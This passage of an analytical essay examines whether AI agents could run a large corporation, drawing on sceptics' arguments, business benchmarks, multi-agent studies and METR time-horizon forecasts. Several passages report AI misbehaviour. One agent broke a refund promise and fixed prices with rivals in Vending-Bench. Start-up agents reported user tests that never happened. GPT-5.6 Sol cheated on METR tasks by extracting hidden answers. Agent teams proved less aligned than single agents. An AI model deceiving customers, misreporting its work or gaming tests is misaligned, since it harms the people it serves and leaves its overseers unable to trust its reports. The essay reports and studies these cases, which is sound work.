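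*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* questions the choice of corporations as the example. If power is the danger, governments are the better comparison, because those of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Their record is also less comforting than that of corporations, since governments have fought world wars and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most cities.

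Some corporations have also gone unchecked for a long time. By the early 19th century, the East India Company had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and ruled much of India for its shareholders. The British government took over its territories in 1858. For about a century, the people it ruled had very little say in how they were governed, though the company never threatened humanity's survival.

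The comparison with corporations holds only to the extent that a corporation-scale AI system would resemble one. If people still ran the system and AI supplied the labor, its leadership would be about as slow and quarrelsome as an ordinary company's, and Grace's argument would apply fairly well. An automated firm of the kind Patel imagines would work much faster, coordinate much better and have hardly any employees who could object. It would therefore lack the weaknesses that Yudkowsky thinks make corporations safe. Grace's argument is thus most reassuring about the early stages of automation.

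### LeCun's two claims

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. He led AI research at Meta before leaving to found a company that works on a different approach. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales lists him among those who doubt that AI systems will gain substantial power.

LeCun thinks that a system trained mainly on text learns too little about the physical world and can't plan properly. He has also argued that long answers go wrong because errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of a fatal mistake, and the mistakes are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at one in a thousand:

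- an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time;
- an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about 0.005% of the time.

LeCun's formula is right, but its assumptions don't fit agents that check their work. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92, using 2.6 billion tokens. Under the formula, a run of that length would have an even chance of success only if the agents made at most one fatal mistake in about 3.75 billion tokens. No model is likely to be that reliable, so the agents presumably corrected many of their mistakes.

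Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, severely criticized Google's claim. Google had not released the code, the logs or the prompt, which was thousands of lines long, and had not checked whether the agents had copied an existing system. The critics still accepted that there was mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

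LeCun might still be right that language models will never match people at everything. Even then, developers could combine them with other methods, including those his own company is working on, and a system could do as much office work as a giant company without understanding the physical world as well as a child does.

He also claims that centralized control is the real danger. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. He wanted developers to publish their models openly instead. He agrees with people such as Ball about this threat, but he thinks warnings about rogue AI make it worse.

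Open-weight models would help against some forms of concentrated control, and might have given the president in the Apex AI story a second opinion. But they wouldn't make everyone equally powerful, because far more people could obtain a model than could afford to run an AI workforce with it. At the rental price used earlier, the chips for 500,000 AI workers would cost about $880 million a year even if the model were free.

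### Where sceptics have already been wrong

In January 2022 LeCun gave an interviewer a simple example of what he believed models can't learn from text. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He thought no text explained this, so even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. One mistaken example doesn't refute his whole position, but he had chosen it to illustrate what he saw as a fundamental limit.

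Kapoor and Narayanan have also made testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A system that could do both would have an unusually direct way to turn its abilities into power. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will reach superhuman forecasting because much of the future is unpredictable for anybody, and extra computing power won't help predict an election if its outcome is truly random.

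The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to influence them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more answers than human persuaders who could earn money for succeeding. Claude also persuaded people to choose wrong answers, which lost them money. The human persuaders weren't trained professionals, and losing a few cents on a quiz is a small sacrifice, so the experiment contradicts the general idea of the prediction more than its exact terms.

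Sceptics have done better at predicting AI's effects on society. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published an essay that tried to describe the world up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. This is one forecaster's record, judged by his critics, but it suggests that claims about what AI can never do deserve less trust than claims that institutions will be slow to use it.

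Narayanan and Kapoor mostly make claims of the second kind. In *At a glance*, the essays they list for the summer of 2026 include "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't" and "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The "yet" in the second title leaves room for agents to improve. The first title makes a stronger claim, though Anthropic's rapid hiring while Claude wrote most of its code is some evidence for it.

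### Who gains from the forecasts

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, responded to OpenAI's 2023 statement two days after it appeared. He thought OpenAI was "no doubt right" about the coming decade, though by leaving out the word "conceivable" he agreed to a stronger claim than the company had made. He objected to the proposed international inspections, which he saw as a bid by the major companies to entrench themselves by burdening new entrants. The statement proposed exempting models below a high threshold of capability, which would protect small projects, but a newcomer that wanted to compete with OpenAI would still have to cross that threshold.

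In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that AI developers present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians by warning of the godlike machine they are building. This helps them raise money and avoid democratic oversight, and it draws attention away from existing harms, such as software that sets the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses. He also points out that since at least the mid-20th century, researchers have been promising human-level AI in a couple of decades, which is soon enough to attract investors but too far away for anyone to be held to it.

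His best evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because it doubted his candor. Most employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days. The board of a company that said it was protecting humanity could not remove him against the wishes of its main investor.

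Downes thinks the companies welcome regulation, while O'Sullivan thinks they use the forecasts to keep it light. A company might want both strict entry rules for rivals and little interference in its own business. But if wanting strict rules and wanting light rules both count as evidence of self-interest, it is hard to say what would count against the charge.

Self-interest also doesn't show that a forecast is false. O'Sullivan's own history of the idea shows that Yudkowsky and others were warning about superintelligence long before OpenAI existed. He replies that money and institutional access spread their ideas, which may be true but doesn't bear on whether the ideas are correct. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to give little weight to a developer's word alone and to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, such as the code and logs that Google did not release. The charge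 applies to some sceptics too. LeCun's former employer gave its models away and stood to gain from light regulation, and his new company will do better if investors lose faith in language models.

O'Sullivan wants public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources, a say for workers in how software manages them, and citizens' assemblies with real authority over controversial uses of AI. He argues that these measures are worth adopting whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. They would also give outsiders some control over a corporation-scale AI system, so people who take the forecasts seriously also have a reason to support the measures.

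## How well AI agents do the work of a business so far

Part of the disagreement is about what AI agents can do for a business today, which researchers can test. They have had agents do freelance projects and office tasks, run vending machines, and work on huge programming jobs. By late 2026, the best agents did well when the instructions were complete and the result was easy to check. They were much worse at noticing their own mistakes, and researchers had only let them run tiny businesses.

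### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects worth a total of $143,991. Most came from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another, a tree-care company, wants a one-minute cartoon advertisement. The agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. It succeeds only if human judges think the work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

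When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 out of 240. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Early reports, including Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, put Fable 5 at 16.1%, because restrictions on the model had interrupted the judges after they had covered only 218 projects. That difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty from having so few projects. If the 240 were a random sample of freelance work, Fable 5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%.

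Not all of the improvement came from better models. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers added software and extended the time limit, so the models and the critic probably account for most of the later rise. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 under nearly the same conditions, though it had a larger budget because it costs more to run.

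The agents often fail in ways that a client would notice. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. Fable 5 made the best of the AI attempts, but the Center thought that a client would still have rejected it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found that about 46% of the earlier agents' failures involved amateurish work and 36% involved missing or unfinished pieces. Some projects failed in more than one way.

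Projects that took people longer weren't harder for the agents. Every model can fail to transcribe music that a skilled person transcribes quickly, while an agent may finish digital drawing in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons, which rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete, are therefore a poor measure of how well agents do this kind of work.

An automated firm would also need AI to check the work, since people would otherwise have to inspect all of it. The Center tried to build such a judge. It opened the files in the proper programs, and the testers tuned it until it agreed with human judges about older models. When it graded newer models, it was far too generous. It approved 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people approved 8.3%. Even if it recognized every good piece of work:

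- it wrongly approved at least 18.8% − 8.3% = 10.5% of the projects;
- at least 10.5 / 18.8, or about 56%, of the work it approved was unacceptable.

For GPT-5.5 the same calculation gives at least 65%. The testers could retune the judge only after people had graded the new models' work. The Center for AI Safety explains that a judge has to operate design software to spot such faults, which agents still do badly. The critic agent did improve the results, so a flawed critic can be useful, but it can't replace the person who decides what goes to the client.

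### Office tasks

Models score far higher on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. A task might be to prepare a sales manager's price quotation or an investigator's report on an insurance claim. Another expert in the field compares the model's answer with a professional's, without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the model's answer or calls it a tie.

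When the test was launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Both the test and the result are OpenAI's own, although the company also reported a score of 80.3% for a rival model, Claude Opus 4.7. If there were no ties, a professional as good as the one who wrote the original answer would score 50%, so experts now usually like the AI's work on these tasks at least as much as the professional's.

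The same model, GPT-5.5, thus scored more than 13 times as high on one test as on the other.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Mostly real freelance projects | Devised by professionals from their own work |
| Typical result | 3D models, video, audio, drawings | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average time a person needs | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it | An expert prefers it to a professional's work or calls it a tie |
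| Best score at launch | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5's score | 6.3% | 84.9% |

Most of the gap seems to come from differences in the kind of work tested. Today's models are much better with text than with pictures and sound, and Brand and Burnham say the freelance projects involve many fiddly details. The freelance test leans toward multimedia partly because judges had to be able to assess the results by looking at or listening to them. It therefore omits much of the writing and analysis that agents do well, and GDPval omits much of the work they do badly. A company that mostly writes reports could expect results closer to GDPval's.

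But neither test covers work that depends on conversation. GDPval excludes tasks that require people to communicate with one another or use a company's own software, and the freelance test excludes projects with direct client contact. Both tests also give the agent the information it needs, whereas employees often have to work out what a vague request means. When OpenAI's researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham therefore think that even perfect scores would mean that people delegate and check more, rather than that AI had replaced whole jobs.

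Checking could use up much of the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens if a professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever the answer isn't good enough. Using their averages:

- the professional alone would need 404 minutes;
- GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and checking its answer takes 109;
- GPT-5's answer falls short 61% of the time, so redoing the work adds 0.61 × 404, or about 246 minutes on average;
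- the total is about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast.

If GPT-5.5 worked at the same speed and fell short 15.1% of the time, the total would drop to about 175 minutes, a 2.3-fold speedup. Even a model that never fell short would give only a 3.6-fold speedup if somebody spent 109 minutes checking each answer. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because people get faster at checking, and somebody often checks human work too. Still, a company that wanted a hundredfold speedup would have to stop checking most of the work.

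A business that relied on these models would have to live with their worst mistakes. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing answers rated about 3% of them catastrophic, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That comes to roughly 18 in every 1,000 tasks. If the same share of GPT-5.5's losing answers were catastrophic, the rate would be about 5 in 1,000, which a consultancy might survive but a hospital shouldn't accept.

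Newer models haven't improved evenly. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra on the short tasks in its own version of GDPval. Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between them. On simulated projects that would last several weeks and involve thousands of files, Astra scored about 90 points higher, which implies that it would win about 63%. These projects are closer to what a firm needs. Astra also completed 69% of a set of business workflows, more than any other model but still far below the rate a firm would need to leave it unattended.

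Clients haven't stopped hiring people, either. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. These findings fit Brand and Burnham's expectation better than they fit a sudden replacement of freelancers. However, larger budgets for AI projects don't prove that freelancers as a group are better off, and OpenAI has an interest in positive findings about jobs.

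### Running a shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether AI agents could make easy business decisions for months without losing track of the money. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with about $840.

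Some runs failed in strange ways that the average doesn't show. The agents' performance often got worse over long runs, even though each step was simple, and Claude's worst run ended with less money than it started with. Collapses typically began with a small mistake, such as believing that a delivery had arrived early. In one run, the agent decided to close the business, found that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Running out of memory didn't seem to cause the collapses, since they didn't coincide with the agents' memory filling up.

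Later models kept going longer and made more money. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, released a version that lasts a simulated year. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, though the company had estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The model also cheated. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and it arranged to fix prices with competing agents. An owner who judged the agent only by its bank balance would have rewarded this cheating. The model had been told to make as much money as it could, and it may have recognized that the business was a simulation, so this doesn't prove it would do the same in a real shop.

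*Project Vend* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose products, set prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The store's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anybody who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind.

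In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop ran on newer models and mostly stopped losing money. Much of the improvement came from people redesigning the job. They gave Claudius better records of its stock and customers, and made it look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. They also gave it an AI boss, which cut discounts by about 80% but handed out more refunds and store credit. The boss approved Claudius's requests to be lenient about eight times as often as it refused them. Claudius was ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions until an employee mentioned a 1958 American law that bans trading onion futures.

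Customers who wanted to cause trouble did much more damage. When The Wall Street Journal put a version of the shop in its newsroom, journalists persuaded the agent to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Most customers wouldn't try to break the agent as the journalists did, but a large company attracts many people who would try just as hard for money.

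The journalist Evan Ratliff went further and staffed a small start-up almost entirely with AI agents, as he recounted in Wired in November 2025. The agents reported progress on user tests that had never happened. When he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the money he had paid for their messages. At other times they did nothing until he told them to act. The start-up still produced a working website after about three months, with help from a human adviser.

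These real trials used models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 could do. They are still useful because they revealed problems that tests of isolated tasks can't, such as agents being too generous to persistent customers. People supplied the premises, the physical labor and the customers, and rebuilt the system when it failed, which is far more help than a phrase like "an AI runs the shop" suggests.

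More recent tests are larger but still small by the standards of real companies. *AutoVend* (2026) lists one that simulates a supermarket, others that simulate a single online store, and one that simulates up to four online stores sharing a warehouse. *AutoVend* adds several vending sites and examines how an agent's performance changes as the business grows. It also warns that a final bank balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded. An agent that can run one store may not be able to run a thousand, because that also requires settling disputes between stores and deciding which to close.

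### Many agents together

A corporation-scale AI system would have to combine the work of many agents, and the most impressive example so far comes from software. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, described how agents had ported it. Porting a program means rewriting it to work in a different form, usually another programming language. The agents produced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, working in about 50 workflows under one engineer's supervision. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the agents, so it gains from the publicity, but outsiders can run the program and look for faults.

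Porting software suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Nobody has to decide which features customers want, and automatic tests can check each piece within minutes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say they think agents struggle most in work such as law or long-term planning, where nobody can check the result immediately and an early mistake affects everything that follows. They call software in general an exception because errors show up quickly.

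Deciding what to do matters in research as well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge a rival version of their own work harshly. Still, programming wasn't the agents' weakness. A company whose agents could build anything but had poor judgment about what was worth building would need people to lead it.

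Adding agents doesn't reliably help. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 setups. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at the same time, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, because coordinating took effort that a single agent would have put into the problem.

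A team of agents can also outperform a single agent simply by using more computing power. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several assistants did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own research questions. But its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. A single agent given the extra tokens might have achieved some of the same gain. This may not matter much to a firm that can afford the tokens, because it gets the better answer either way.

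Errors spread through teams in ways that depend on who checks them. Kim and colleagues found that agents working independently amplified errors about 17-fold compared with a single agent, while a coordinator kept this to about 4-fold. Some arithmetic shows why checking matters so much. Suppose that a job passes through 50 agents and that each one introduces a serious error 2% of the time:

- if nobody checks, the chance that the job comes out right is 0.98^50, or about 36%;
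- if a coordinator catches half of the errors, it is 0.99^50, or about 61%;
- if the coordinator catches nine out of ten, it is 0.998^50, or about 90%.

The coordinator's skill therefore matters more than the number of workers. Copies of one model tend to miss the same errors, which makes the third case hard to reach without people or a different model. Reid and colleagues add that businesses often care more about whether an agent does a task every time than about whether it can do it at all. An agent that gets 95% of invoices right may be less useful than a slower system whose mistakes are predictable.

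Teams may also be worse at respecting limits. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, set in a consultancy and a software team. The teams achieved the business goals better, but their work was less aligned, even though every member was a model that behaved acceptably alone. One plausible explanation is that dividing up a job hides its purpose. An agent asked to write a sales script may not know that another agent has found the product to be harmful.

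Twelve tasks can't establish that every AI organization behaves this way, and better instructions might fix some of the problem. But given this result, a developer that tests one agent thoroughly and finds it safe can't assume that ten thousand copies, each doing a small part of the work, will be safe too. The unauthorized teamwork in the Hugging Face incident supports the same conclusion, though those agents were pursuing test scores and not a company's profits.

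### More activity, but how much more output?

A company's agents may do a lot of work without increasing its sales much. The best evidence comes from software, because programmers have used agents longest and leave detailed records. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that AI had led to 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. But a pull request may fix a serious fault or only a punctuation error, and somebody usually has to review it before it has any effect.

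Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work further in September 2026. They found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but increased releases, the versions that users actually get, by only 30%. According to an account from MIT Sloan, downloads didn't rise correspondingly. If both figures applied to the same programmers:

- coding activity would be 2.8 times what it was before;
- releases would be 1.3 times what they were;
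- each release would involve 2.8 / 1.3, or about 2.2, times as much coding activity as before.

Some of that extra activity may have gone into making each release better, which a count of releases would miss. Programmers may also be doing work they would once have skipped as not worth the effort. The simpler explanation is that reviewing, testing and choosing features still take human time, so these steps limit the total, as the earlier bottleneck formula predicts. Downloads depend on what users need, and cheaper programming doesn't make users need twice as many programs.

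Surveys of whole companies show a similar gap between use and results. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who said AI had affected their company's operating profit at all stayed at 37%. These figures are managers' estimates, and managers may not know how much profit to credit to AI. Companies also often pay for new technology well before it earns anything, as they did when factories switched to electricity. Still, if agents were already doing a large part of these companies' work at a fraction of the cost, more managers would probably have noticed an effect on profit.

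These studies mostly cover companies where people use AI as a tool, so they don't rule out that a firm designed around agents would do much better. They do make Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts of AI-written code a less convincing measure of progress toward such a firm, because a corporation has to turn code, reports and messages into something customers pay for.

### A result that would settle it

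High output per employee wouldn't prove that AI was running a firm. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic adds a little over $5 million of value a year for each employee, but people still direct it. A better test would be to count the decisions AI makes, which would require a record of who chose the products, set the prices, signed up the suppliers, settled the disputes and decided where to invest.

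A convincing case that AI agents can run a business might be a firm with $100 million of value added a year, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's. AI agents would make nearly all of its decisions for at least a year, and people would do only physical work and whatever the law reserves for them. The customers would be strangers spending their own money, not colleagues or fans of the project, and some would try to cheat. An outside auditor would check the accounts and a complete log of every time a person stepped in. The firm would have to make a profit after paying market prices for computing power and human help, and do about as well as similar firms run by people.

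An agent should also have to cope with a problem its designers hadn't prepared it for, such as the loss of its main supplier or a lawsuit. It can run a business smoothly for months because its designers made the hard choices in advance. If they rewrite its instructions after every crisis, as people did between the two phases of Project Vend, they are still managing the firm.

One successful firm might just be lucky. Suppose a developer starts 20 firms, each with a 5% chance of doing well by luck alone. The chance that at least one does well is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so the developer would also have to report how many firms it started and what happened to the rest.

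## How soon it could come and whether one developer could pull far ahead

No AI firm has passed a test like that, so forecasts rely on trends in what models can do and on guesses about whether those trends will speed up. The biggest unknown is how strong the research feedback loop will be, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further. People call a very fast loop an intelligence explosion. If the loop stays weak, progress should continue at roughly its recent pace, and developers a few months apart will stay close together. With a strong loop, AI might do a large corporation's work long before 2033, and a developer with a small lead could soon be far ahead.

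### How METR measures progress

The most widely quoted measure is METR's time horizon, which comes from giving the same software tasks to skilled people and AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

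METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write such a curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. Those two figures determine the rest:

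- for 80% success, (25/137)^b must equal 0.25, so b is about 0.8;
- for 99% success, (t/137)^b must equal 1/99, so t is about half a minute.

The last result extrapolates the curve far beyond the data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Still, a business that needs almost perfect work can trust an agent only with tasks much shorter than the headline figure. Running a failed task again would often be useless, because on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

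METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year, and perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates put the recent pace at one doubling about every four months, or eightfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a revision in January 2026, interprets the new figures as tenfold growth a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the speed to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and developers can't keep raising the share of computing power they devote to it forever.

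In spring 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times as long, so a horizon of one working year is about seven doublings away:

- at four months each, seven doublings take 28 months and end in summer 2028;
- at seven months each, they take about four years and end in spring 2030;
- at a year each, they end in spring 2033, just before the ten years in OpenAI's statement run out.

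Even if progress slowed severely, there would therefore still be time for models to reach a 50% success rate on year-long tasks like METR's. It is much less certain that such models could do a corporation's work.

### Tasks that the best models have outgrown

A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only five take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR therefore calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress, which is too wide to show whether progress had recently accelerated.

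Cheating made the next estimate less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such cases, and METR didn't trust either number.

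On 20 November 2026 METR published a replacement, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which includes far longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress continued exponentially on tasks that a computer can score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Models did worse when the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

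Models are also getting better at designing tests. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. This is compatible with the previous finding only if the bar is lower than being useful to METR's staff. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

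This pattern probably arises because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer at once, as it often can in programming and mathematics. A choice between two research directions may take a year to prove right or wrong, so it gives a model very little to learn from.

### A long task is not an organization

METR says that even a horizon of eight hours wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come with complete instructions and suit somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, while most employees rely on knowledge of their colleagues and customers built up over years. The original tasks also lacked conditions that a company faces every day. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, they involved no other agents to work with or compete against, and they rarely limited resources or punished mistakes.

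Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, though the horizons themselves differed greatly. The trend therefore seems to carry over to other work better than any particular number of hours does.

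Doing an organization's work can also be easier than completing one long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Much of a large corporation's work can be divided in the same way, so AI agents limited to tasks that take people a few hours could do it under human managers, if they were reliable enough. An automated firm would also need AI for work that can't be divided this way, such as deciding what to sell over several years while rivals respond. Success at solitary programming tasks, even long ones, is weak evidence of that ability.

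### What the forecasts predict

Published forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, largely because they are about different things. The AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff. In its AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, AI passes the best human programmers in early 2027. OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That date is the company's goal, not an independent estimate.

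Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has one question about "weakly general" AI, which must pass a set of tests on a computer, and another with harder requirements, including assembling a model car from instructions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that such AI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

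| Forecaster | What would have to exist | Date | Compared with May 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario | AI that programs better than the best people | Early 2027 | About 6 years before |
| OpenAI (a target) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | About 5 years before |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Nearly 5 years before |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system, with some robotics | October 2032 | 7 months before |
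| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top professionals in all office occupations | 2050, if before 2100 | About 17 years after |

None of these is a forecast of a corporation-scale AI system. An automated coder would be able to do much less than such a system. The institute's definition requires more in one respect, because a corporation needs only the skills its own business uses. An insurer run largely by AI agents, for example, wouldn't need them to be outstanding architects. Somebody could therefore accept the experts' median of 2050 and still expect AI to match one giant company's output by 2033. Even if OpenAI's date is right, though, AI might not do a giant company's work within months of it, because dealing with customers and regulators and doing physical work could all take longer than research.

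Forecasters have erred in both directions. In August 2025 a commenter in tdo's thread noted that AI 2027's faster trend line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. Another pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a programming test, was 75%, while AI 2027 had forecast 85% by the end of that month.

A year later, forecasts were underestimating progress instead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers progress at Anthropic in autumn 2026 to be several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An error of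 several months in either direction matters much less for a forecast about 2033 than for one about 2027.

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would greatly affect the future. According to Common Dreams, he warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people might lose control of them. The outlet took the post as a reaction to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Wang presumably sees unreleased models, so his alarm is worth taking seriously, but outsiders can't check such a warning. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein was just as certain that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming".

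### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

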